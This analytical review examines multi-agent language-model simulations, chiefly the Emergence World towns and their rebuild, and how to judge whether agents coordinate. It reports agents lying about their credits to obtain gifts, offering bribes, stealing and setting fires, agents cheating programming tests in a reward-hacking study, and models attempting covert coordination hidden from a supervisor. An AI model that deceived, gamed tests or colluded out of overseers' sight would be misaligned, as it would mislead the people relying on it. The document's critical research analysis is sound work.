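Each resident's energy falls constantly, and a resident dies when it reaches zero. To recharge, residents must go home and spend ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Everyone starts with three credits. Every few days, residents present their recent achievements at a monument called the Victory Arch and vote on who deserves more credits. They can also give each other credits or steal them.

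Any resident can propose a law, which passes if 70% of all residents support it. In a town of ten, the proposer needs six others to vote for it. A separate language-model agent, which the residents can't see, then carries out the decision. A law can change the constitution, add a tool, create a new resident or remove an existing one. Residents die only if they are removed by vote or run out of energy.

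The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but nothing in the town enforced them. Residents could file complaints at the police station. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, examined the logs and found that these complaints had no effect.

The prompts were also inconsistent about violence. Besides energy, each resident needs influence. The suggested ways to gain it include writing a good blog post, getting a proposal accepted, and punching and intimidating people, followed by a reminder that physical violence is criminal. The description of the arson tool reserves it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". The prompts therefore encouraged some of the crime, but they were the same in every town, so they can't by themselves explain why one model's residents committed hundreds of crimes and another's committed none.

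### Five different outcomes

The four models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. Akkil and colleagues chose cheaper models than each company's best because ten agents had to run for 15 days. They ran each configuration several times and report that the broad outcome was the same each time, but the published figures come from one run per town.

| Town | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Votes in favour | Articles added to constitution | Confirmed deceptions |
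|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 98% | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 55–85% | 12 | 5 |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | High, on few proposals | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | No votes | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 or 237 | About 55% | 15 | 12 |

A crime here is a successful punch, theft or act of arson. The paper shows most of the totals only as lines on a graph, so the numbers in the table come from the company's blog post, where Akkil and colleagues give 352 crimes for the mixed town. The paper's breakdown by resident adds up to only 237, and neither document explains the difference.

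In the Grok town, Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, punched Anchor within hours of the start, and Anchor hit back in the same minute. About an hour later, Flora, whose job was to manage the town's resources, threatened Anchor and stole its credits. Five residents had broken the rules by the end of the first day, and all of the residents were dead after about four days.

The GPT-5-mini town was peaceful but inactive. Residents made proposals, but nobody voted on them, and all ten died within a week because they didn't do what they needed to survive. Gemini's residents all survived despite persistent crime. They had long philosophical conversations and told each other elaborate stories about the town. These stories had no basis in the recorded events, and Akkil and colleagues call this "shared hallucination".

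The paper labels each outcome, but the labels don't always match its own definitions. It defines collapse as losing more than half of the residents before the 15 days end. Three of the five towns collapsed by that definition, but the paper applies the label only to the Grok town. It classifies the GPT-5-mini town as "dysfunction without governance", a category for towns whose population is intact.

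### The indicators

Akkil and colleagues score each town on 11 indicators. Survival, crime, voting and deception are the most useful for judging whether a town worked. Several others mainly measure how busy the residents were. The mixed town ranked first in places visited, variety of tools used and amount of public writing, although seven of its residents died.

Inequality is harder to compare between towns than it looks. The researchers measure it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount. Its maximum for n people, reached when one person owns everything, is

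(n − 1) / n

The maximum Gini coefficient is 0.90 for ten residents but 0.67 for three. The Claude town had a coefficient of 0.48 among ten residents. The mixed town had 0.59 among its three survivors, which means that one of them held about nine-tenths of the credits. The mixed town was therefore far more unequal than the two figures suggest, although a single gift between survivors could have changed the result completely.

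The indicators also count relationships. Residents label each other using 20 types, such as collaborator, rival and best friend. Gemini's residents declared 43 of the 90 possible relationships, counting each direction separately. Claude's declared about 32 but used only five types, compared with 12 in the mixed town.

### Did the Claude town deliberate?

Over 15 days, residents of the Claude town cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour, with only about seven against. Akkil and colleagues consider an approval rate of 55% to 85% healthy and anything higher a "rubber stamp", but they also describe the town as having "stable deliberative governance". In their blog post, they note that meaningful dissent was largely absent.

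The voting system could have hidden some opposition. A proposal passes automatically once six residents besides the proposer have voted for it, so up to three others might never get to vote. The average of 5.7 votes per proposal fits this pattern.

However, automatic passage is unlikely to have hidden very much. Suppose that for every proposal, seven of the other nine residents are in favour and two are against, and that they vote in random order. Each opponent has a six in eight chance of voting before the sixth supporter. On average, the town would then record 1.5 votes against for every six in favour:

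1.5 / (6 + 1.5) = 20%

That is close to the true level of opposition, two in nine, or 22%. For the recorded figure to be 2%, opponents would have to vote late almost every time or stay away from the town hall.

Residents might also have settled their disagreements before a unanimous vote, since they can comment on a proposal and its author can revise it. But the town's pace didn't leave much room for debate. It passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactive residents, a system of reputation scores and a requirement that public claims be testable. By the second day, it had approved every proposal submitted.

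Claude's residents voted for nearly everything, despite a warning in the prompt not to "simply vote 'for' everything". Conformity is the more likely explanation. Residents in Smallville also tended to agree to whatever others suggested. Akkil and colleagues could test this by having one resident propose something plainly harmful, such as giving all the credits to Anchor, and seeing whether the others vote it down.

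Conformity may have helped the town survive, since residents who agree about everything have little reason to fight. But the same conformity would be a weakness if a resident started proposing bad laws.

### Lies about credits

The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions. In a typical case, a resident announced it had no credits and would shut down unless somebody gave it one, but the town's records showed that it had credits left.

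To find such statements, Akkil and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify all 70,489 actions in the five towns. They then checked each suspected deception against the records of payments, votes and events, because the classifier was often wrong. Of the 28 statements it flagged in the mixed town, the researchers could confirm only 12 as deceptive. Some of the others were true. When a resident of the Gemini town complained that Anvil had stolen credits and set a building on fire, the classifier labeled the complaint a fabrication, but the logs showed that Anvil had done both.

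The Claude total of 18 excludes 11 statements from two experiments that the residents designed. In one, Anvil asked Spark to publish a claim they both knew was false, to see how the others would react. Whether this counts as deception is debatable, since the residents had announced the experiments as tests.

The totals also exaggerate the differences between towns. A lie that a resident tells to five others counts as five deceptions, and all 29 flagged statements in the Claude town came from about six episodes. The Claude town also lasted much longer than the Grok town. It had 18 confirmed deceptions in 15 days, or 1.2 a day, while the Grok town had four in about four days, or about one a day.

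We can confirm from the records that a statement was false, but not that the agent meant to deceive. In the Grok town, Mira kept telling people that it was dying and needed one credit, although it had about 15. It never used them to recharge, and it died, like everyone else in that town. If Mira had wanted to cheat its neighbours, it would presumably have spent the credits on staying alive. It may have failed to connect its credits with its energy, even though the prompt explained both. Claude's residents did recharge, so deliberate deception is more plausible in their case.

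Other forms of corruption rarely went beyond offers. Residents of the Grok town offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times. Across all five towns, the researchers could confirm only two completed vote trades and no completed bribes. One of the trades took place in the mixed town, where the resident who had received the credits later returned them and said its vote was not for sale.

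Akkil and colleagues argue that the first week shows how a town will turn out, so early monitoring might predict later trouble. This fits the crime figures, but not the deceptions in the Claude town. The classifier flagged none there in the first nine days, so a week of monitoring would have missed them.

### Who broke the rules in the mixed town?

Akkil and colleagues' most important claim concerns normative drift, a change in how far an agent keeps to rules after it has lived among other agents. They argue that safety is partly a property of the whole population, because models behaved differently in the mixed town than among copies of themselves. This is what each resident of the mixed town did:

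| Resident | Model | Thefts | Fires | Other violations | Share of its actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | Gemini | 9 | 28 | 77 | 7.8% |
| Mira | Gemini | 11 | 25 | 66 | 3.1% |
| Anchor | Gemini | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.6% |
| Blackbox | Grok | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1.4% |
| Anvil | Grok | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Genome | Grok | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Horizon | GPT-5-mini | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2.0% |
| Spark | GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
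| Kade | Claude | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.07% |
| Lovely | Claude | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Flora and Mira committed 91% of the violations. The paper's appendix lists 56 fires for Flora, which is twice the table's figure for her and one more than its total for the whole town. The exact numbers are therefore uncertain, but these two residents clearly caused most of the trouble. Residents running on Gemini also told 10 of the 12 confirmed lies, and those running on Claude told none.

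Kade is the clearest example of possible drift. In the Claude town, Kade broke no rules in 1,826 actions. In the mixed town, Flora burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions.

The contrast between Kade's two records is weaker than it looks. If Kade had been equally likely to break a rule in both towns, its rate in the mixed town would predict

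1,826 × 3 / 4,122 ≈ 1.3 violations

in the Claude town. With violations that rare, there would be about a 26% chance of seeing none at all. The true chance is probably higher, because all three violations belonged to one dispute. On the other hand, none of the other nine residents in the Claude town broke a rule either, which suggests that the difference isn't just luck.

Even if the difference is real, Kade's norms may not have changed, and it may have been provoked for the first time. Nobody burned down its home in the Claude town, so its behaviour there doesn't show how it would have reacted. Kade also went back to obeying the rules after those three acts, which suggests retaliation more than a lasting change. Researchers could test this by moving Kade to a peaceful town with its memories intact. If it kept stealing there, drift would be the better explanation.

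In their blog post, Akkil and colleagues wrote that "Claude-based agents" had adopted intimidation and theft when they shared a town with agents running on other models, but only Kade, one of the two residents running on Claude, did so. The other, Lovely, lived through the same fires and committed no violations. On the twelfth day, Lovely published a statistical analysis of the town's behaviour that cited earlier work by Kade and made four predictions to check later. It also built a brick monument to the dead. The researchers present this as self-organised science, although the prompts had encouraged it. Every resident's prompt described scientific exploration as the town's richest calling, and Lovely's role was to preserve shared history.

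### What one mixed town can show

Residents running on Grok changed the most. Violations made up 4.6% of their actions in the Grok town but 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a law-abiding majority restrained them, but elsewhere in the paper they praise Lovely and Kade for continuing their research among a "high-violation majority". Most residents of the mixed town did obey the rules nearly all the time, but two repeatedly set buildings on fire.

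A simpler explanation is that the two Grok figures come from different sets of characters. In the Grok town, Grok played all ten residents, including Anchor, who was supposed to provoke conflict, and Flora, whose profile encourages it to destabilise rivals. In the mixed town, Grok played only Genome, Anvil and Blackbox. A fair comparison would use the same three characters in both towns, but the paper doesn't report one.

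Akkil and colleagues argue that the model matters more than the role. In the towns with a single model, Claude committed no crimes across all ten roles, while Gemini committed 683 in the same roles. This is better evidence than the comparison Akkil and colleagues cite, in which Kade's violation rate was 3.6% on Grok and 0.07% on Claude. The Grok figure comes from the Grok town and the Claude figure from the mixed town, so Kade's neighbours changed along with its model.

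Crime in the mixed town levelled off late in the run, by which time seven residents had died. The paper suggests that the residents may have learned restraint, but the blog post links the levelling-off to the deaths. One would expect fewer crimes with most of the residents gone, especially if the dead included the main offenders.

Akkil and colleagues repeated their configurations, but they report only that the general outcomes were consistent. They don't say whether Kade stole in the other mixed runs, or whether the residents on Grok were calm in all of them. The published run shows that a character that obeyed every rule among copies of its own model can break some of them in a more violent town, but it can't show how often this happens or whether the neighbours' behaviour caused it.

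A stronger experiment would run the mixed town many times and rotate the models through the roles, so that Claude sometimes played Flora and Gemini sometimes played Lovely. A second set of runs could replace the worst offender with a peaceful character. If the other residents then committed fewer violations, that would be good evidence that bad behaviour spreads.

The three survivors of the mixed town tried to increase their numbers. They approved a new resident called Lux, and the town hall marked the decision as carried out, but the software never created Lux. Kade and Lovely published a welcome letter, and the survivors spent several days preparing for Lux's arrival.

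### A second team rebuilds the town

In November 2026, Hyland-Wood and colleagues published results from their rebuilt version of Emergence World. They work for CoordX, which develops technology for controlling how agents interact. Emergence AI had released its prompts, character profiles and logs but not the software that ran the town, so they wrote their own.

In the new version, all the residents ran on a newer Grok model because the one Akkil and colleagues had used was no longer available. The towns lasted two or three game days instead of 15, and needs such as energy ran down five times faster. Residents had 39 tools and could earn credits by working. From the second study onwards, punching or threatening someone raised a resident's influence and therefore its wages. The team adjusted these settings in trial runs until the town was as violent as they wanted, so the amount of crime was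 partly their choice.

The variation between runs is more informative. In the first study, three towns had the same rules and no enforcement. One had 33 crimes and kept seven of its ten residents. The other two had four crimes between them and collapsed because most residents ran out of energy. In the second study, the number of crimes ranged from 2 to 123 across five runs with identical rules.

Akkil and colleagues describe several runs of each town in the original paper, which contradicts the CoordX paper's statement that they ran only one per model. But only one run of each has published figures, so readers can't tell how much the results varied between runs. The difference between no crimes in the Claude town and 683 in the Gemini town is probably too large to be chance, especially if the pattern held in every run. It is much less certain whether Grok's residents are less crime-prone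 than Gemini's, or whether a mixed town is safer than a Gemini town. Longer runs might even out some of the randomness, but an early fight could also change how a whole town develops.

One resident of the rebuilt town, Anchor, committed 827 of the 917 crimes in the second study, or 90%. Its profile, which CoordX copied from the original, contains an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict" and gives "physical confrontations" as a possible way to do so. Anchor's share was 80% in the five standard towns without enforcement. When others reported Anchor, it treated the report as more of the conflict its profile called for.

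A count of crimes in a Grok town may therefore mostly measure how Grok plays one aggressive character, Anchor. Anchor's profile encouraged violence, but the models differed in how readily they acted on it. Claude played Anchor from nearly the same profile without attacking anyone, and in the mixed town, Gemini's Anchor committed only three of the 237 violations. Crime in the original Grok town may also have been more widespread, since five residents had already broken the rules on the first day.

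Hyland-Wood and colleagues also found that blocking prohibited actions in advance prevented crime, while punishing offenders afterwards did not stop the main offender. All three authors helped to design the blocking technology, so they had a commercial reason to want this result. However, they registered their hypotheses beforehand and published every run, including the trial runs. Their findings about Anchor and the variation between runs are less open to suspicion, because neither makes the product look better.

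### Testing the headlines

Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, reported in Fortune that Grok had "committed 180 crimes" and gone extinct within four days. IFLScience also linked a violent crime spree to the collapse of Grok's society. Both facts are correct, but it is doubtful that the crimes caused the collapse. Euronews reported that residents could die only by running out of energy or losing a vote, so nobody could be beaten to death.

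Hyland-Wood and colleagues read the original logs as showing that residents died from lost energy. The logs also show residents dying with unspent credits, as Mira apparently did, which is a reason to doubt that violence contributed through the theft of credits people needed to recharge. Another reason is that everyone in the Gemini town survived a similar crime rate. It had 683 crimes in 15 days and the Grok town had 183 in about four, or roughly 46 a day in each. Grok's residents seem to have died mainly because they neglected to recharge. The GPT-5-mini residents also died from neglecting their survival, in a town with hardly any crime.

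According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the researchers behind the project believe that the agents committed crimes because they had plenty of time to develop distinct personalities. The logs don't support this very well. Grok's residents were punching and robbing each other on the first day, and their personalities came from profiles the researchers had written. Time may better explain the Claude town's lies, which appeared only in the second week.

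"Claude was the safest" is a fair description of the crime and survival figures, but it leaves out the 18 confirmed deceptions and applies to only one inexpensive model from each company. Akkil and colleagues have announced a second season with stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. If the pattern repeats, that would be much better evidence that the companies' models differ.

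Some accounts also got facts wrong. Moneywise reported 204 crimes in the Grok town instead of 183. The OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, includes an AI-generated summary that places the experiment in New York, but only the town's clock and weather came from there. The fires destroyed nothing outside the simulation.

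An agent named Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal, which it called "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence" in its diary. Verdict repeated the company's description of the vote as the "first recorded instance of an AI agent choosing to self-terminate". The vote was unusual, but it removed only a character in a simulation and left the underlying model intact. The diary entry is also weak evidence of a wish to die, because the model was writing as a character in a story where removal was a possible ending. The Gemini agents in Minecraft also killed their own characters, simply to reset the dragon.

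## How to tell whether agents coordinated

Agents coordinate when they take account of what the others are doing and the group does better as a result. Reaching the goal doesn't show either of these, since four agents that ignore each other can also finish a job. The table compares the evidence from the main cases.

| Case | Arrangement | What the prompts and setup supplied | What the agents added | Runs | Control with no communication or one agent |
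|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuisineWorld | Central planner, two to four cooks | Recipes, hints, a demonstration | Who does which job | Three per score | Neither |
| Smallville | 25 agents with separate memories | Biographies, the plan for a party | Invitations, decorating | One | Neither |
| Project Sid, tax vote | 25 citizens, three campaigners, an election manager | Tax law, voting, the campaigners' views | Amendments, changed payments | Four per side of the campaign | Neither |
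| MineCollab | Two to five agents that talk in pairs | Split recipes and materials, an instruction to talk | Who fetches what | 6 to 14 tasks per condition in the recipe tests | No communication |
| Parallel planning and acting | Three agents with a shared memory | A library that completes whole jobs | Who fetches what | Repeated runs of eight tasks | One agent, but on a smaller budget |
| ALEM | Decentralised teams | Rules, specialist roles | Meeting points, trades | Ten games per difficulty level for the costliest models | No messages |
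| Gemini 4 team | Four agents with chat and a shared memory | The goal, instructions to share work and notes | Roles, rescues, a shared bug fix | One | Neither |
| Cooperate to Compete | Four rivals | Secret objectives, private negotiation | Alliances, betrayals | 162 starting positions | One player unable to negotiate |
| Emergence World | Five towns of ten agents | Profiles, needs, rules | New laws, feuds | Several per town, one published | Neither |

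None of the studies in the table compared its team with one agent that had the same total computing budget.

### The cost of a team

A team of four usually generates several times as much text as a lone agent, and extra computation often improves results whether or not anybody cooperates. A fair measure of what teamwork adds is therefore the gain at equal budget:

gain(B) = S_team(B) − S_single(B)

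Here S is the average score and B is the total budget, which the members of the team have to share.

Suppose one agent with a million tokens finds a diamond in 30% of games, while a team of four, with a million tokens each, finds one in 60%. The team seems to have gained 30 percentage points, but it spent four million tokens. A lone agent could spend the same amount on four separate games. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

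1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%

At equal budget the gain is 60 − 76 = −16 points, so four agents working independently would have done better. Splitting the single agent's budget across four attempts makes sense only when one success is enough. If every game matters, the single agent should spend all four million tokens on one attempt, and finding out how well it would do requires an experiment.

Matching budgets is harder than the formula suggests. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares single models with teams on questions that require several facts. In one test with Gemini 2.5 Flash and a budget of 1,000 tokens, a single agent answered 55.1% correctly, and a team working in sequence answered 50.7%. With 100 tokens, the smallest budget, the team answered 46.2% correctly and the single agent 33.3%. But the team barely kept to that budget, and its visible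 text averaged 527 words, compared with 138 for the single agent. The researchers matched the budgets they requested rather than the tokens actually used, because they considered the usage counts unreliable. The team's lead at 100 tokens may therefore come from writing nearly four times as much.

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It compares two single-agent methods, repeated sampling and self-revision, with two kinds of team at matched computing budgets. With well-chosen settings, the teams were more efficient. The best was a mixture of agents, in which several models draft answers and another combines them. The two papers use different team designs and count computation differently, so neither settles whether teams are worthwhile in general, let alone in games.

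Faldor and colleagues report a cost of $520 for the Minecraft dragon run, which covers only the four players up to the win. The whole session, including the Observer and a day of play afterwards, cost $810. Anyone who wants to give a single agent the same budget has to decide whether the Observer was part of the team.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, approached the cost from the other side. They chose puzzles that one agent can usually solve alone and measured how much two agents lose by sharing them. A lone agent saw the whole puzzle, answered it and reviewed its answer once. In the paired version, two copies of the same model each saw part of the puzzle and could exchange messages for up to 50 rounds. The tax is the difference between the scores:

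tax = S_whole − S_pair

Across 32 kinds of puzzle and 11 models, pairs scored an average of 28% lower than a single agent, and the weakest models scored about 50% lower. Some of this loss might come from the difficulty of combining two partial descriptions rather than from working with a partner, so Sun and colleagues ran a control in which one agent received both parts separately.

| Type of puzzle | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both parts | Two agents, one part each |
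|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as mazes | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
| Relational, such as family trees | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
| Constraints, such as timetables | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

On the spatial puzzles, fitting the parts together lowered the score by 0.049 points, and dividing the parts between two agents lowered it by another 0.273, which is 85% of the total loss. The experiment did not equalise tokens, but a shortage of computation is unlikely to explain the second drop, because the pairs had many more chances to correct themselves than the lone agent did.

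The tax covers only what agents lose by working as a team. A second agent has little to contribute to a maze that the first can solve, whereas four Minecraft characters can gather different things at once. The gain at equal budget is the advantage of working in parallel minus the losses from conversation and misunderstandings. The tax was not universal even on the puzzles, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better in pairs than alone on the constraint puzzles.

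### Agreement without messages

Most teams in the table consist of copies of one model. Copies tend to respond alike, so they may make matching choices without exchanging any information.

People can do this too. If two strangers each have to name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if they match, random choices succeed 1% of the time. In practice, many people choose 1, 50 or 100. These are focal points, options that stand out for reasons unrelated to the prize. Researchers measure such agreement with the coordination index, the probability that two randomly selected players made the same choice:

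CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where n is the number of players and mⱼ is the number who chose option j. If six of ten players say 50, three say 1 and one says 100, the index is (30 + 6 + 0)/90 = 0.40, or 40 times the rate for random choices.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models two sets of 14 questions that groups of about 50 people had answered in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told only to pick an answer, the models agreed with each other more than people did. When told to coordinate, they were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, some of which depended on cultural associations. The models matched or outperformed people when asked for the most culturally relevant answer.

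More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option in a shuffled list. Models from the same family also agreed more than models from different families. A team of copies of one model may therefore look well coordinated partly because its members share habits, and it may lose that advantage when a different model joins.

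Deciding how much agreement is surprising requires a baseline, and game theory offers one. Suppose Ana and Ben, the two Minecraft characters from the first section, must each go to the forest or the cave without talking. They gain only if they meet, but Ana prefers the forest and Ben the cave. Ana's payoff comes first:

| | Ben: forest | Ben: cave |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: forest | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Ana: cave | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

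A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Meeting in the forest and meeting in the cave are both equilibria, and Ana and Ben cannot tell from the payoffs which to choose. In the third equilibrium, both choose at random. If Ana goes to the forest with probability p, Ben's expected payoff is 2p in the forest and 3(1 − p) in the cave. He has no preference when these are equal, at p = 0.6. By the same reasoning, Ben goes to the forest with probability 0.4. They meet 48% of the time, and each earns 1.2 on average.

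If two copies of a model both go to the forest, they earn 3 and 2 without sending a message. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, used this kind of comparison to test 13 models. They told each agent that the other players ran on the same model, allowed no communication and played every game once from scratch. Their score for results above the benchmark is

s = (a − N) / (O − N)

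where a is the players' combined payoff, N the combined payoff in the worst symmetric equilibrium and O the best possible total. With the payoffs above and random play as the benchmark, N is 2.4 and O is 5. Agents that met 80% of the time would earn 4 and score 0.62. Results below the benchmark are negative, down to −1.

With two players, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of seven types of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna reached or came close to it in four. Smaller open models did well in some games where players had to choose the same action, but several scored below −0.5 when players had to choose different ones. Two copies of a model that reason identically will make the same choice, so both will go for the wood, for example, and neither will collect the stone.

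A division of labour is better evidence of coordination than a shared choice, but it isn't conclusive. Minecraft characters have different names and start in different places, so copies of the same model can split up because each goes to the nearest resource. In the Gemini team, two copies proposed different plans within a minute of each other, so shared habits alone can't explain how the agents settled on roles. It's unclear how much their discussion contributed.

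Sinishaw and colleagues also tested groups of four to six agents, split into two teams. With two possible actions, eight of the 11 open models scored below the benchmark in three of the games. With three actions, almost all scored below it in nearly every game. Gemma 4 e4B, one of the two best models, scored between 0.00 and 0.49 with two actions and between −0.12 and 0.24 with three. Each extra action multiplies the ways a team can divide up, so an agent has more possibilities to consider.

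We can infer little about the strongest models from this decline, because the group tests included only models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Running the two large ones would have cost too much. The group games also differed from the two-player games in more than the number of players. For the agents in the table, a more useful test is to stop the same team from communicating. When researchers did this in ALEM, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept about 30% of its coordination score. That 30% includes anything the agents achieved by watching each other, having the same habits or getting lucky.

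### What the final score hides

Teamwork often depends on one agent discovering something and telling the others, who then act on it. In MineCollab, a team scored zero whether an agent named Jill failed to explain a recipe or her teammate Andy misunderstood her explanation, so the score alone doesn't show which step failed. Success can be just as ambiguous, since a team may reach the right result without following these steps.

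Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, measured the parts of the chain separately. Economists speak of moral hazard in a team when one member has to make an effort that mostly benefits the others and that they can't easily observe. In Malenfant's text game, each agent chooses from a list of options whose values are visible. One option is secretly unsafe, and only another agent can find out which. To do so, that agent must pay a fee and give up the chance to earn a reward for its own work. It can then post a warning on a shared board before everyone makes a final choice.

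One test used a scripted partner, so that the team succeeded if the agent paid for the information and failed if it didn't. With two agents and Malenfant's rewards, paying changes the agent's own payoff by

α − 0.35 − k

where α is its share of the team's reward, 0.35 the reward it gives up and k the fee. If the fee is 0.10, a selfish agent should pay only when its share is above 0.45. The two agents together would gain 1 − 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.55 from the payment, however they divided the reward.

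OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol behaved much as this calculation predicts, switching on average within 0.013 of the predicted share. Anthropic's Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of the cases where paying reduced its own reward, even though it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In some of its explanations, it acknowledged the loss and gave priority to protecting the other agent. A model that withholds information may therefore have calculated correctly, in which case teaching it to reason better would not make it a better teammate.

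Fable 5 behaved quite differently when it played the full game without a scripted partner. Its agents requested information 56% of the time when there was no fee, yet the team never succeeded. A reader who saw only the final score would think the agents had not tried to help each other.

An optimiser called GEPA, which had a model repeatedly rewrite its own instructions to improve its score, raised the team success of a model called Muse Spark 1.1 from 22.2% to 100%. Requests for information fell from 51.1% to 0.3%, and the agents told each other almost nothing. They could still succeed because the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one in this version of the game, and the new instructions relied on this pattern. When Malenfant removed the pattern, success fell to 12.5%. When the option with the lowest value became the unsafe one, success fell to zero.

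In Minecraft, too, four agents that have memorized the guides may have less to tell one another, so the Gemini team's low message rate might reflect prior knowledge as much as efficient coordination. The log does contain one message that can be traced to a change in the agents' code, from gyldenia's warning about Mineflayer's crafting function to the fix in all four agents' programs. How much the warning helped is less certain, because nobody measured how much time the fix saved.

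*The Collaboration Tax* looks for similar breaks in conversations between pairs of agents. It checks whether the agents' claims had a source, whether either agent asked the other for a specific fact, whether they combined their information, and whether the partner rechecked the answer. About two-thirds of the failed conversations lacked at least two of these. In one map puzzle, Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped the rows and columns of walls it could see. Its partner corrected other coordinates but never questioned the walls, so the pair planned a route using an incorrect map.

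Adding an instruction for each of the four steps recovered 38% (±14 percentage points) of the lost performance. The paper gives two figures for the average improvement in score, 0.079 and 0.037, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The improvement suggests that some of the failures came from how the agents talked rather than from an inability to solve the puzzles.

### Episodes chosen afterwards

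A long run produces thousands of events, and researchers naturally write about the interesting ones. Suppose they would be impressed by any of 20 kinds of behaviour, each of which has a 5% chance of appearing by accident. The chance of seeing at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Researchers who choose what to look for after a run can report a striking episode from most runs, even if the agents never coordinate. Faldor and colleagues describe five practices in the Gemini team, from specialisation to correcting false reports, and do not mention choosing them beforehand. The episodes are in the log, so they did happen, but the way they were selected makes it hard to say how typical they were.

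Pre-registration deals with this by having researchers record their predictions, sample size and analysis before they collect data. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) pre-registered 17 experiments on agents that could cheat at programming tasks. Before each experiment, Vaid fixed the main outcome, the analysis code and a range for each predicted result. The paper labels a combined analysis as planned later. Outsiders can't yet check the protocols because they were in the project's own repository, which Vaid intends to release when the article is published.

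These experiments also show why a plan needs good controls. In the first round, when agents had not yet seen any of their teammates' work, 33% of those in teams cheated, compared with 7% of agents working alone. Vaid calls this cheating spontaneous, and no prompt had asked for it, but the difference between teams and lone agents came from the wording of the prompt. The team instructions contained an extra sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 agents in teams did.

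Repeating a run shows how much of the result was luck. After one win in one attempt, a researcher can rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates below 5%. Ten wins in ten attempts would rule out rates below 74%, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. The variation between runs matters as much as the average. In the rebuilt version of Emergence World, runs with identical rules had between 2 and 123 crimes.

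Researchers can also automate the search for group behaviour. With Fig, the system that Gu and colleagues used to study deception and betrayal, researchers have to describe the behaviour they are looking for before they see the games. A language model breaks that description into more specific actions and picks suitable games from a catalogue of 135, or invents new ones. A coding agent then changes the rules, the opponents or the player's instructions to create an opportunity for the behaviour. Other models and automatic checks judge whether the player attempted it, carried it out and succeeded.

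Five models attempted covert coordination, meaning cooperation that players hide from others or from a supervisor, in 13.3% of episodes. In the seven scenarios with a matching control game, the changes that Fig made lowered the rate by 0.2 percentage points (confidence interval −4.3 to 3.8). Creating an opportunity to collude was apparently not enough to make the models take it. Some scenarios also contained explicit instructions against acting in secret, which may have discouraged them. Cooperation rose by 14.7 points, but this could also be due to chance, since the confidence interval (−2.7 to 35.1) includes zero.

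Automatic judges make mistakes too. Fig's standard judge agreed with human reviewers on 86% of the cases from existing games and 89% of those from new ones. In one generated game, a player mistook the number of people in a location for its payoff, concluded that an ally had betrayed it, and started recruiting others. This looked like covert coordination, but it began with a misunderstanding of the rules.

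Fig costs about $210 per behaviour, not counting the cost of playing the games, which is cheap compared with having people design dozens of scenarios. But it can only test for behaviours that somebody has already named, so it would not have revealed that villagers might combine a search party with a religious festival.

### What to report, and when one run is enough

Before claiming that coordination emerged, a study should at least report:

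- the complete prompts, profiles and rules, so that readers can see which behaviours the researchers seeded
- the number of runs, including failures and trial runs, and how much the results varied
- the score of one agent with the same total budget
- the score of the same team without messages or shared notes
- how often agents found useful information, passed it on and acted on it
- which behaviours the researchers decided to count before the run.

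If researchers can run only one of the two controls, removing communication is the better test of coordination because it shows whether the agents' messages made a difference. The comparison with a single agent shows whether the team was worth the resources it used, but agents can coordinate very well on a job that one of them could have done with fewer resources.

A single exploratory run can still be valuable. It can show that something is possible, as when four Gemini agents killed a dragon, and it also reveals behaviour that the researchers would not have thought to measure. Requiring ten runs and three controls from the start would have made a project as expensive as Smallville very difficult to attempt.

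The sensible next step is to test one observation from such a run. The crafting warning is a good candidate because it came early. Researchers could run the Gemini team for an hour in each of ten new worlds, once with communication and once without, and count how often each agent ran into a problem that a teammate had already solved. The original run cost about $19 an hour at the introductory price, so the 20 games would cost roughly $380.

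## What shared game worlds reveal about safety

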